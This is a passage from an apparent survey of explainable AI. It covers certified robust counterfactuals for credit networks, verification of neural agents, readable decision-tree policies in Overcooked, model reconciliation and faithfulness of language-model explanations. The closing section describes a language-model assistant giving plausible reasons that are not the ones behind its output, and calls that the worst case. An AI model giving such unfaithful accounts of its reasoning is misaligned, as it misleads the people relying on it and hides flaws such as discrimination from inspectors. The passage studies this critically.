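2. Otherwise the verifier returns an application that the network approves. This becomes the explanation.
3. The program then looks for the largest margin around it, by binary search between 0 and a chosen maximum $\delta$. It tests the midpoint, moves up if the verifier proves that margin and down if it doesn't, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.
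4. It returns the explanation along with the largest margin proved.

If the maximum margin for our applicant is 0.1 and step 2 returns income 0.69 and debt 0.40, the search first tries a margin of 0.05. This fails because income 0.64 with debt 0.45 scores −0.12. A margin of 0.025 also fails, but 0.0125 and then 0.01875 hold, and the search converges on 0.02. With the maximum of 2 and the tolerance of 0.0001 used in Leofante and Lomuscio's experiments, the search takes 15 such queries.

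If step 2 had returned income 0.65, the search would have gone down to zero. The algorithm measures the margin of the explanation it has found but doesn't move the explanation to increase that margin. A user who finds the margin too small has to ask for another explanation. "Certified" here means the stated margin is proven, however small.

Both algorithms also work for semifactuals, which describe a change that would not have altered the output ("even with 0.05 more income, the network would still have refused you"). For a semifactual, the verifier has to prove that the output stays the same throughout the region.

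### Results for credit applications

Leofante and Lomuscio trained three networks on home-equity credit applications, each with 23 entries. Each network had three hidden layers, of 128, 256 or 512 units. They compared their approach only with the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), which searches with gradients. For each network, they generated 100 counterfactuals with CEM and checked them with the verifier Venus, allowing up to an hour per query.

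| CEM counterfactuals proved robust, of 100 (Leofante and Lomuscio) | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 128 | 100 | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| Layers of 256 | 100 | 25 | 0 (1 undecided) | 0 |
| Layers of 512 | 100 | 5 (23 undecided) | 0 (4 undecided) | 0 (7 undecided) |

At a margin of 0.5, 44% of the explanations failed on the smallest network, 75% on the middle one, and between 72% and 95% on the largest, depending on the undecided cases. CEM's semifactuals held up better. At the same margin, the verifier proved 100 of them robust on the smallest network, 57 on the middle one and 48 on the largest.

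Leofante and Lomuscio state these margins on the scale of the original entries, which in their sample applications are whole numbers, several of them counts of credit accounts. An applicant who ends up with one account more or fewer than advised has deviated by 1, a margin at which almost no explanation remained valid. But the verifier treats the entries as continuous and lets all 23 deviate at once in the most damaging combination. Some of the failures it found are applications that nobody could submit, with 1.2 of something that comes only in whole units. The table shows how close the explanations lie to the boundary, but it would be a poor estimate of how often real applicants get a second refusal.

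Checking the smallest network took 1.5 seconds or less on average, even for a margin of 5. On the largest network, the average rose from 0.19 seconds for a margin of 0.1 to 156 seconds for 0.5 and 382 seconds for 5. Most of the timeouts for that network's counterfactuals occurred at a margin of 0.5, probably because larger regions contain refused applications that a verifier can find easily.

Leofante and Lomuscio also ran their own generating algorithm, again reporting results for 100 applications per network.

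| Network and search distance ε (Leofante and Lomuscio) | Explanations found | Average proven margin | Average seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 128, ε = 0.5 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Layers of 128, ε = 2 | 62 | 0.03 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Layers of 256, ε = 0.5 | 16 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Layers of 256, ε = 2 | 53 | 0.05 | 120 | 36 |
| Layers of 512, ε = 0.5 | 16 | 0.03 | 153 | 1 |
| Layers of 512, ε = 2 | 12 | 0.07 | 1,232 | 88 |

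The average margins are tiny. If both experiments measure margins on the same scale, as the worked examples suggest, the certified explanations were on average more fragile than CEM's, which all had margins of at least 0.1. One possible reason is that the verifier can stop at any application the network approves, even one that barely qualifies, while CEM may go slightly past the approval threshold. The advantage of the new algorithm is that users know the margin and can reject explanations with a small one.

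In their best example, the algorithm proved a margin of 1.8. But that explanation changes all 23 entries of the application, by up to 5 each, so it's hard to imagine anyone following it. Leofante and Lomuscio deliberately left closeness and sparsity out of these experiments. They tested actionability on the smallest network, by allowing only four entries to change. No counterfactual existed within a distance of 0.1, and even at a distance of 5 the algorithm found only 15. But fixing the other 19 entries makes the search easier, so they could extend it to distances of up to 30, where it found 50 robust explanations in an average of 9.8 seconds each.

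### Results for traffic signs

The other case study used a network with about five million adjustable values to sort small pictures of German traffic signs into 43 classes, with nobody following its advice. The explanations address whether the network would still recognise a sign in different light. They are semifactuals, such as "it would have read this as the same sign even if the picture had been darker".

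A change in lighting affects all the pixels in a picture together, so checking every combination of changes to individual pixels is unnecessary, and it would be infeasible anyway. Leofante and Lomuscio modelled the change as $\alpha x + \beta$, where $x$ is the original picture, $\alpha$ is contrast and $\beta$ is brightness. They added this formula to the front of the network as a layer whose inputs are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A verifier then only has to search a two-dimensional region, although the network behind that layer is as large as before.

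They took 50 pictures and had a user choose three ranges of contrast and brightness for each. Their other verifier, VeriNet, proved the output stable in 11 of the 150 cases, found a failure in 98, and ran out of time in 41. A proof took 0.7 seconds on average, and finding a failure took 1.4 seconds. The 98 failures are more worrying if the chosen ranges were narrow. If VeriNet proves the output stable, the user can move sliders for contrast and brightness and see a range of pictures, all with a proven output. If it finds a failure, she sees a picture that the network gets wrong, which may well be the more useful explanation for a developer.

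### What a margin costs

In our network, robust advice requires the applicant to raise her income by 0.19 instead of 0.15. As long as her debt stays below 0.5, each unit of margin adds two units to the required rise, one to cover a shortfall in income and one to cover extra debt.

| Margin in both entries | Income to aim for | Rise from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
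| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

If her debt were fixed by contract, a margin of 0.02 in income alone would require only 0.67. With 23 uncertain entries instead of two, the worst case adds up 23 possible errors, so a large margin on every entry can make approval impossible. Using the same $\delta$ for every entry is also rather arbitrary when one counts months and another is a percentage. Leofante and Lomuscio concede that regions of this shape may not fit the network's boundary and can make the proven margin too conservative.

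A weaker guarantee requires a smaller rise in income. Suppose the applicant's two errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.02 and 0.02. Her chance of approval is 50% if she aims for 0.65, 87.5% if she aims for 0.67 and 97% if she aims for 0.68. The final 0.01 of income needed for certainty therefore adds only 3 percentage points. Leofante and Lomuscio object that an earlier probabilistic method by Pawelczyk and colleagues can miss cases in which the explanation fails. That's true, but an applicant may sensibly prefer a 97% chance to aiming for a larger pay rise that she might never get. The worst-case guarantee makes more sense for traffic signs, where one failure could kill someone.

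### Retrained and competing networks

Intervals can also describe a network that has changed. In the seminar slides, Leofante explains a method he developed with Jiang, Rago and Toni. It assumes that retraining keeps the network's structure and changes each weight by no more than a fixed amount. The method replaces each weight with a range, which gives an "interval network" that represents all the possible retrained networks. If the lowest possible score for a counterfactual is still high enough, the advice still holds after any retraining within those limits.

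Suppose retraining moves each of the three numbers in our network's output layer (2, −1 and −0.5) by up to 0.05. The old advice of 0.65 could then score as low as $1.95 \times 0.25 - 0.55 = -0.06$. The advice of 0.69 scores at least $1.95 \times 0.29 - 0.55 \approx 0.02$, so it is robust to this retraining as well as to deviations of 0.02. But it isn't robust to both together, because an applicant who arrives with income 0.67 and debt 0.42 scores −0.06 if the three numbers have moved in the worst direction. A bank that expects both would have to certify the advice against both at once and ask for still more income.

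The method also depends on a good estimate of how much the weights will change. A network trained from scratch may have quite different weights, even if it makes much the same decisions. Leofante reports that robustness falls as the permitted change grows, even for methods designed to be robust.

In *Rigorous probabilistic guarantees for robust counterfactual explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved that computing this kind of robustness exactly is NP-complete, so they gave a probabilistic guarantee instead. The simplest way to get one is to draw random networks from the permitted range and test the advice on each. As with tests of an agent, 300 successes in a row suggest a failure rate of at most about 1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network, which is a great advantage over complete verification. However, the 1% figure applies only if retraining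 is like a random draw, which it isn't, because new data push the weights in a particular direction.

The approach in *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) produced more robust explanations than existing methods on four datasets. Marzari and colleagues also extended it to transformers for tabular data, a newer type of network.

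Leofante describes how to join equally accurate networks that give conflicting answers into one large "product network". All of them receive the same application, and a few added layers combine their outputs into a number that is 0 only if every network gives the desired answer. A standard solver can then search for an application that makes this number 0. For the applicant with debt 0.65, it would return an income of 0.975 rather than 0.90. The product network grows only in proportion to the number of networks in it, but determining whether such an application exists is again NP-complete. Sometimes none exists, and the bank then learns that no single piece of advice would work for all its networks.

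Leofante's follow-up project, *ConTrust*, lists further work on the same problems, including a 2023 method that makes counterfactuals both provably robust and plausible, and a 2024 method that uses argumentation to reconcile disagreeing models. Verifiers have also improved. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports useful formal explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear units, compared with 1,536 in the largest of Leofante and Lomuscio's credit networks. However, these explanations identify which parts of an input are enough to fix the output when the rest varies within set limits. They are a different type of explanation, so the result doesn't show that certified advice to applicants has become as easy to compute.

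### Verifying the agent instead of the explanation

One can also try to prove directly that a neural agent won't do something harmful. Lomuscio and several colleagues have developed this approach for agents that act over time.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) studied agents that perceive the world through a neural network and choose their actions with conventional program logic. They showed how to verify claims about what a group of agents can achieve within a limited number of steps, whatever the other agents do, by translating each claim into a mixed-integer program. In principle this method never gives a wrong answer, but this verification problem is at least as hard as any in the class PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than checking a single explanation.

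In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) went on to verify agents with memory that interact with an uncertain environment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for claims about what happens over time, such as that an agent always stays in a safe area, or reaches its target and remains there. They were the first to verify claims with no time limit for such agents, using standard test environments with one or several agents. For claims with a time limit, their method was about ten times faster than earlier ones.

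Nobody can prove something about an unlimited future by checking one step after another. It's enough, however, to find a region that the agent can never leave. Suppose a robot should stay near the middle of a corridor. Let $s$ be its distance from the centre line, negative on the left, and suppose that its network always corrects half of that distance while disturbances push it by up to 0.1. Its next position is

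$$s' = 0.5\,s + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1.$$

If $s$ is between −0.2 and 0.2, then so is $s'$, since $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2$. A robot that starts in this strip will therefore stay in it forever. Someone who only wants to know that the robot won't hit the wall doesn't need its individual movements explained.

Direct verification could remove some of the need for robust explanations. In our credit network, income enters the score only through $h_1$, which has a positive weight, so a higher income can never turn an approval into a refusal. Unlike a certificate for a counterfactual, which covers one applicant near one piece of advice, this proof holds for every applicant.

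Before verification can begin, someone has to state the property and supply a model of the environment. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* covers systems that can be described with piecewise-linear functions. A corridor may fit that description, but a human partner is harder to model. If the model lets her do anything, the verifier may be unable to prove any guarantee. If it restricts her, the proof no longer applies once she breaks the restrictions. A proof that a kitchen robot never bumps into its partner also wouldn't help her predict which pot it will go to next, and verifying Hanabi agents wouldn't make their private codes easier to read.

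### Whether a certificate justifies trust

Leofante and Lomuscio argue that fragile explanations reduce trust, because a person who follows an explanation's advice and still fails will doubt the next one. They also suggest that a fragile explanation is probably an artefact and doesn't reflect the network's real logic.

The second claim seems too strong. Under the rule that income must exceed debt by 0.25, the nearest counterfactual has no margin, yet it reflects the rule perfectly. Every rule with a sharp threshold has such points. A small margin may indicate an adversarial example, but it may equally mean that the program found the nearest input with the other output, as its designers asked. Telling the two apart requires evidence about whether the change makes sense, such as whether people with those figures repay more often.

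The first claim is plausible, and a certificate gives an applicant grounds for one specific expectation. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the contract is "come within 0.02 of these figures and this network will approve you", and a valid proof warrants her trust in that contract. The proof doesn't cover a retrained network or a loan officer who overrules the output.

The certificate also doesn't show whether the network lends sensibly. The scores around income 0.69 and debt 0.40 lie between 0 and 0.16 whether 95% of such borrowers repay or only 50%. A network that had learned to reject everyone from a certain district could have wide, valid margins. The certificate does little to help the loan officer decide which outputs to follow unless outputs with larger margins are right more often. They might be, since cases near a boundary are often doubtful, but the bank would have to compare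 margins with repayments to find out.

Leofante and Lomuscio tested networks but did not measure people's trust. A useful study would adapt Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. It would give some participants certified advice and others ordinary advice, let them carry it out imperfectly, and secretly vary how good the network's decisions are. If certificates raised people's trust in the decisions by the same amount for a good network and a bad one, that extra trust would be unwarranted, even though every certificate was correct.

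## Explaining what a learned teammate does over time

An explanation of a refused loan can cover just that one output. But a person cooking with a neural agent sees it make many small moves, and the reason for any one of them may be something several steps ahead or what the person is likely to do.

Suppose a pot still needs one onion and both cooks have empty hands. If one fetches the onion and the other a plate, they serve the soup on time and earn 20 points. If both fetch onions, the soup is late and earns 8, and if both fetch plates, they earn nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that the partner goes for the onion. The agent's expected points are

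$$\text{plate: } 20p, \qquad \text{onion: } 8p + 20(1-p),$$

so the plate is the better choice when $p > 0.625$. An agent that trained with partners who nearly always brought the onion will fetch the plate. Another that trained with plate-carriers will fetch the onion, although the kitchen looks exactly the same. A counterfactual such as "with a full pot, it would have waited" could be correct for either agent. It wouldn't tell the person that the soup now depends on her bringing an onion.

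People find it hard to work out an agent's goal by watching. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) showed 300 online workers short sequences of four to eight moves on a grid and asked which of two goals each player was heading for. Even with a bonus for each correct answer, the workers were right about ordinary agents only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

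### A policy in the form of a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of if-then rules that a person can follow from the situation to the action. It can be built to imitate a neural network. A program records the network's action in each situation, then looks for the yes-or-no questions that best predict those actions. These questions form a tree that people can read while the network continues to play.

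The tree is only a copy of the network, so it will sometimes predict the wrong move. If it agrees with the network on 98% of moves and the errors are independent, it has a 13% chance of matching 100 moves in a row. The disagreements may also be concentrated in unusual situations, where the partner most needs an explanation. A larger tree can copy the network more closely, but a person can't keep a thousand branches in mind while cooking.

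The alternative is to let the tree play instead of the network, so that there is no copy to go wrong. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had a language model write such a tree for Overcooked. The model received the rules of the game, a list of possible actions and a few example scenes. It then went through ten rounds of the following steps:

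1. The language model writes one tree that predicts what the partner is doing and another that chooses the agent's action in light of that prediction.
2. It translates both trees into ordinary program code.
3. The code plays with an artificial partner. A separate program turns actions such as "pick up an onion" into individual steps and records which actions failed and which predictions were wrong.
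4. If the score is at least as good as the best so far, the new trees replace the old ones. Otherwise the old ones stay.
5. The language model reads the record of the best version, picks out a rule that seems to have done damage, and proposes a change to it for the next round.

One prediction rule is that a partner who has just picked up an onion will put it in a pot. In one kitchen, the first version of the action tree fetched a plate whenever a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. A later version fetched the plate only when every pot was full. With this and other repairs, the average score rose from 160 to 187. A developer can read such a change in a few seconds, whereas retraining a network may alter thousands of weights at once.

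Zhang and colleagues tested the trees in five kitchens and both player positions, alongside artificial partners that had played no part in writing them. The trees had the best average score in eight of the ten combinations. The reported 35.4% advantage is over the average of all the other agents, including some weak ones, so a comparison with the best agents is more useful. Averaged over the ten combinations, the published scores are 154 for the trees, 144 for the better of two agents that consult a language model during play, and 119 for the best neural agent. The finished trees needed no language model and took about 97% less time per decision than the two agents that did.

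So in this game, making the policy readable didn't reduce performance. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the neural agents. People chose which facts the tree could use and which actions it could take, and a hand-written program found the path to each onion. A typical neural agent has to learn its movements from scratch.

The trees did worst in a kitchen where neither cook can reach everything, so they have to pass ingredients across a counter. As the second player, the tree averaged 36 points, compared with 61 for the best neural agent. Zhang and colleagues think the rules, though each was readable, had come to rely on the habits of the partner that helped produce them, such as when it left an onion on the counter. This reliance is a milder version of the private conventions that self-play produces in Hanabi.

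They also tested the method with 20 volunteers, nearly all new to the game, who had at least five practice rounds. In all five kitchens, the full version scored higher on average than both a version whose action rules ignored the prediction and a version that made no prediction. With artificial partners, the version that ignored the prediction had done better than the full version in six of the ten combinations, so the prediction seems to have been more useful with people. The experiment measured only points and didn't test whether reading the tree helps a person predict the agent or play better with it.

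### Key states of a joint strategy

Two people carrying boxes through a heavy door usually agree beforehand on who will hold it. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wanted robots to do something similar. Their method shows the person a few moments from the joint plan instead of explaining each move.

The method starts with records of many completed games, played by people or simulated agents. A clustering program sorts these games into groups that follow roughly the same strategy. For each strategy, another program looks for landmarks, which are states that every game in the group passes through. The first landmark is a point where the strategies are about to diverge, which the program finds by measuring how much the probabilities of the next actions differ between strategies. The result is a short series of pictures, and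 a language model writes a caption of fewer than 15 words for each step between them.

In one of the two test games, a person and a robot have to bring two jewels out of a maze. Each jewel is behind a door that stays open only while someone stands on a button elsewhere, so one player has to hold the door open for the other. An explanation might show the person on the upper button while the robot takes the upper jewel, then the two in reversed roles. In the other game, a person and two robots have to cross the same space without colliding.

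Pandya and colleagues recruited 49 people and had usable data from 43 in each game. Participants saw landmark pictures, a video that paused at the landmarks, an ordinary video of the strategy, or no explanation. They played once with the robot after the first explanation, tried the remaining strategies, and then played with a new robot that followed a random strategy without announcing it.

| Compared with no explanation (Pandya and colleagues) | Maze | Crossing without collisions |
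|---|---|---|
| First game | Faster with landmarks, no clear gain from ordinary video | Faster with all three kinds |
| How well the team seemed to coordinate | No clear difference | Better with all three kinds |
| Number of strategies the team tried | More with landmarks, no clear gain from ordinary video | More with all three kinds |
| Game with a new robot | No clear difference | No clear difference |

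This is good evidence that an explanation can improve a joint result, because the participants played with the robot and the researchers measured how long the team took. But the groups were small, and only seven or eight people received no explanation. The benefit also didn't carry over to the new robot. By then everyone had practised the same layout several times, which may have made up for the lack of an explanation.

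A learned policy provided the maze strategies, but it didn't play in the main experiment. It had failed so often in a pilot that only 25% of participants could finish the game with it for one strategy. Pandya and colleagues replaced it with a planner that moves from one landmark to the next and infers the person's strategy from her first moves. The planner is designed to follow the pictures, whereas a neural agent might depart from them halfway through and leave the person waiting on a button unnecessarily.

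The method also needs a task with a manageable number of distinct strategies. A kitchen with three pots and changing orders might allow so many strategies that choosing which to show becomes a separate problem.

### Putting questions to a simulator

Landmarks describe what the team is going to do. If the agent has already done something surprising, the person may want to know what caused it, and in a system with several agents the cause is often another agent. A program can test this by rerunning the situation with one agent's action changed and letting the others react.

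*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the experiments. AXIS needs a question from the user, a record of what happened, and a simulator that can predict how all the agents would act in altered circumstances. The language model can remove an agent, add one, change what an agent does from a given moment on, or query what an agent was doing at some point.

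In one example, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. AXIS converts the positions, speeds and manoeuvres of the nearby cars into text. The language model has the simulator remove a second car, and this time the first car stays in its lane. It then has the simulator keep the first car in its lane with the second car present, and the drive is less safe and less efficient. A check on a third car shows that it made no difference. The language model drafts an explanation after each test and combines the drafts at the end. The final explanation is that the second car had cut in and was slowing the first one down.

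The idea comes from a psychological theory about which causes people pick out. If a drunk driver hits a tree, most people blame the drink, even though the collision also required the tree to be there. According to the theory, they imagine many similar drives, in which whether the driver crashes depends much more on the drinking than on that particular tree. AXIS actually runs such variations, though it can try only a few.

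Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios. With all five models, its explanations scored at least 7.7% higher for correctness than the baseline explanations. With four of the models, they also made predictions of a car's goal 23% more accurate. But another language model did the evaluation, so these results don't show that a person would have understood the explanations better, let alone driven better alongside the car. The simulated cars chose their actions with search algorithms, but AXIS should also work for neural agents because it only needs to run them.

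AXIS can fail if the simulator is wrong, and a human partner is difficult to simulate. In another of their experiments, Yu and colleagues compared ways of predicting people's moves on a grid. A method that assumed people take the shortest path was right only 45% of the time. A network trained on recorded games was right 79% of the time on new players from the same experiment, and 73% of the time in a later experiment. If each move is predicted correctly 73% of the time and errors are independent, a simulated person would match the real one for ten moves in a row only about 4% of the time. The simulated person might still end up in the right place, but an explanation that begins "if you had gone for the onion" would be rather speculative.

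The language model can also choose uninformative tests or describe the results incorrectly. Unfaithful explanations from language models are a problem well beyond this method. AXIS needs several rounds of simulation and writing for each answer, so it seems better suited to reviewing a drive afterwards than to helping someone during it.

### Correcting the person's picture of the task

An agent's plan may also look wrong because the person has outdated information. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a robot searching a collapsed building and its commander outside. The commander's map predates the disaster, but the robot can see where rubble blocks the way and where walls have fallen. The table gives a small example with made-up travel times.

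| Route | What the robot knows | What the commander's map shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blocked | Open, 5 minutes |
| B | Open, 8 minutes | Blocked |
| C | Blocked | Open, 12 minutes |

The robot takes route B, which the commander thinks is impossible. Model reconciliation means correcting her map until the robot's plan makes sense to her. More precisely, an explanation is complete if, in her corrected model $\widehat{M}$, no other plan costs less than the robot's plan $\pi$:

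$$C_{\widehat{M}}(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} C_{\widehat{M}}(\pi').$$

The robot could send all three corrections, but in a large building the list might be very long. It could instead mention only what concerns its own plan, which is that B is open. The commander would then know that the robot can get through, but would still wonder why it isn't taking A. The smallest complete explanation is that B is open and A is blocked. She doesn't need to know about C, because it looks slower than B even on her old map.

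To produce this explanation, a program searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal. A set that is enough for one plan can undermine the explanation of an earlier plan, so another version of the method looks for corrections that remain valid whatever the robot has to explain later.

Chakraborti and colleagues first asked 22 people to play the robot's part and explain 12 plans by marking up a teammate's map. The 12 people who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference. Most explanations from the ten who had to be brief were the smallest that were still complete. This suggests the method resembles how people explain things when communication is limited.

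In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were usually right, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. When the explanation was complete, the right answer was always "this is the best plan", so a participant could have answered correctly by believing whatever the robot sent. But people also did well on the few maps where a partial explanation showed only that the plan was possible, which suggests that they were checking what it sent. They judged plans without carrying out any part of the rescue, so the study didn't measure joint performance.

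The robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the commander expects. In the study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that matched the person's map needed no corrections, but their average cost was 16. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. These averages come from partly different maps, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but predictable behaviour clearly raised plan costs here. Even so, participants asked for an explanation of about a third of the plans that were optimal on their own map.

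Model reconciliation is harder to apply to a neural agent. The rescue robot has an explicit map and a list of what its actions do, so a program can compare these with the commander's. Many neural agents go straight from observation to action and contain no such list. A developer would have to write a model of the task under which the agent's behaviour looks sensible, and that model might be wrong in the same way as a tree that imitates the agent. The method also requires a model of what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues gave both maps to the program, but a person who cooks with an agent doesn't provide a description of her beliefs beforehand.

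A neural agent can learn behaviour that people find easier to interpret. Yu and colleagues gave an agent extra reward during training when a simulated observer could infer its goal from its moves. People then inferred the agent's goals more accurately, especially when the simulated observer expected human-like moves rather than perfect ones.

They also trained an agent with simulated partners who watch it and adapt to what they think it is doing. In a final experiment, 400 workers each played 30 games with one of five kinds of agent, and this agent achieved significantly better joint results than the other four. It didn't receive the bonus for readable moves, so the improvement may have come from the agent learning that people will adapt, rather than from people understanding it better. In simulations where the partner ignored what it was doing, it did slightly worse than an agent trained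 on ordinary human behaviour (0.58 against 0.63).

### Explanations during play

Pandya and colleagues gave participants explanations before each game. An agent can also explain itself during the game, but then people have to divide their attention between the explanation and the game. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) reviews several experiments with such explanations, which had mixed results.

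Paleja and colleagues (2021) reported that, in a Minecraft experiment, the effect of an agent's explanations depended on the player's skill. Novices did better when the agent reported what it was doing, but seeing its whole decision tree didn't help them. Experts did worse with explanations, presumably because these interrupted coordination that was already going well. Participants rated the explaining agents more favourably whether or not their own performance improved. The agent's policy was hand-written, and its job was to gather and build things for the person, so these results may not apply to a learned agent that works as an equal partner.

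Fernandes and Sardinha tested a learned agent in Overcooked. Its policy has two levels. A neural "manager" picks one of 12 subtasks, such as "place onion in pot" or "serve soup", and a "worker" chooses the individual movements for that subtask. The program can report the current subtask without a separate explanation method, because the manager's choice determines which movements follow, but it can't report why the manager chose that subtask.

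In a pilot with eight students, a continuous stream of reports was overwhelming, partly because the manager can change its decision at every time step, ten times a second. The final system sent messages mainly when the person was in the way, when the agent started an essential step or a new subtask, or when the agent had walked some distance, and it left at least six seconds between messages. An 80-second game still has room for about 13 messages, and if each takes two seconds to read, reading them takes almost a third of the game.

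The 38 participants, mostly experienced gamers, each played four games. One group had a silent agent, another saw the messages at the bottom of the screen, and the third heard the same messages in a computer voice.

| Average (Fernandes and Sardinha) | Silent agent | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Game score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
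| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Neither the difference in scores ($p = 0.136$ for the silent agent against both kinds of explanation together) nor the difference in improvement ($p = 0.087$) was statistically significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but the figures are also consistent with those groups simply having started lower. Straight lines with these averages and slopes start at about 118 points for the silent agent and about 100 for both kinds of explanation, and only the speech group has caught up by the fourth game. The explanations could have distracted people at first, but several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later games, so the lower start may just be chance. The study was too small to detect anything but large effects on performance.

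The clearest result was that spoken explanations weakened people's sense of working in alliance with the agent. This difference remained significant after correcting for tests of 13 ratings, and people who read the explanations didn't differ significantly from those with a silent agent. Higher workload was probably not the cause, because people who heard the agent didn't report more mental effort than those who read its messages.

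Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this result to people taking a spoken "I'll get the soup" as a promise. The manager chooses again at every step, so its messages don't commit it to anything. One participant who read the messages noticed that, in the last two games, the agent repeatedly announced one thing and did another. If Fernandes and Sardinha are right, the messages were faithful, because they reported what determined the agent's movements at that moment, but they were a poor guide to the next few seconds. An unpleasant voice could also be part of the reason, since the speech group had only ten people and the voice varied between browsers.

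One proposal is an agent that stays with each subtask for longer, so that its announcements mean something. Such an agent would be easier to plan around but slower to react when the person gets to an onion first. Another is to give the agent a model of its partner. One participant said he would rather hear "get out of the way" than what the agent was trying to serve, and an agent can say that at the right moment only if it has some idea of what he is doing.

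Among the other experiments they review, one from 2011 found that explanations improved people's experience but not the team's performance. In another, with unmanned vehicles, a more transparent assistant raised both trust and performance. In a third, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an opaque Overcooked agent's next moves and displayed the predictions on screen, which improved coordination. The predictions show the human partner at a glance what she needs to know to avoid a collision, but they don't give reasons for the agent's moves.

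### A readable policy or a stronger opaque one

The main argument for making the policy itself readable is that the policy then serves as its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the behaviour. A person who reads the tree's rule about plates knows what the agent will do in that situation, and a developer who dislikes the rule can change it without changing the others. With an opaque agent, any explanation method adds its own errors, and the partner and developer may be unable to tell whether an error comes from the agent or the explanation.

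The argument for an opaque agent is that a readable policy may be weaker, and understanding an agent doesn't in itself raise the team's score. If an opaque agent earns 20 points more per game than a tree, people would have to coordinate with the tree well enough to close that gap. Fernandes and Sardinha's results give little reason to expect a gain of that size from explanations during play, at least for experienced gamers. Developers can also explain an opaque agent well enough for some purposes, as the displayed predictions show.

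How well a readable policy performs compared with an opaque one depends on the task. In Overcooked, the trees written by a language model did better on average than the neural agents they were compared with, so the usual reason for accepting an opaque policy, better performance, is weak there. But a dozen facts, such as who is holding what and which pots are full, describe most of what matters in that game. A household robot gets camera images. A tree could choose the robot's actions only after a neural network had turned those images into facts such as "the pan is hot", and that network would be opaque. A person could read the tree's rules but couldn't tell from them why the network had classified the pan as hot.

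The value of a readable policy also depends on who reads it. It is a large advantage for a developer or safety inspector, who has time to go through a tree branch by branch before anyone uses the agent. A player in the middle of a game can't read a tree, and the novices in Paleja and colleagues' study got no benefit from seeing one. Such a player is probably better off with a short briefing on the joint strategy beforehand and an agent that then sticks to it. A two-level policy partly meets both needs. The worker can be an opaque network as long as the subtasks have names that people understand, but the manager has to keep to its choices long enough for its partner to use them.

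## Explanations in the agent's own words

An agent built on a language model can give its reasons in ordinary prose, which doesn't need translating as a self-play agent's private code would. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its output. Suppose a loan officer's language-model assistant recommends refusing an application "because the applicant's income is unconfirmed". The unconfirmed income may have been the deciding factor, but it could also have been the applicant's postcode, and the assistant may have mentioned income only because people often give that reason for refusing a loan.

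### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that led to the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

The pneumonia network that rated patients with asthma as low risk shows how much an explanation's faithfulness can differ from its plausibility. "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" would be faithful, and its absurdity would alert a doctor to the flaw. "Low risk, because the patient is young and breathing normally" would sound much more plausible but hide the flaw. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the program's real reasoning.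 They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Careful reading doesn't reveal whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already have to understand the model, so they wouldn't need the explanation. When researchers ask readers to rate explanations, they therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

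Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that is supposed to highlight the words its answer depended on. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this program, although every explanation was false. A loan officer could use it like a confidence score, to separate right outputs from wrong ones, but it wouldn't tell an applicant why the bank refused her or help an inspector look for discrimination.

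Some researchers now score plausibility and faithfulness separately. In *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model's answer to a question about transplanting kidneys from elderly donors scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. The scores come from different formulas, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning. Programs calculated the plausibility score without asking any readers.

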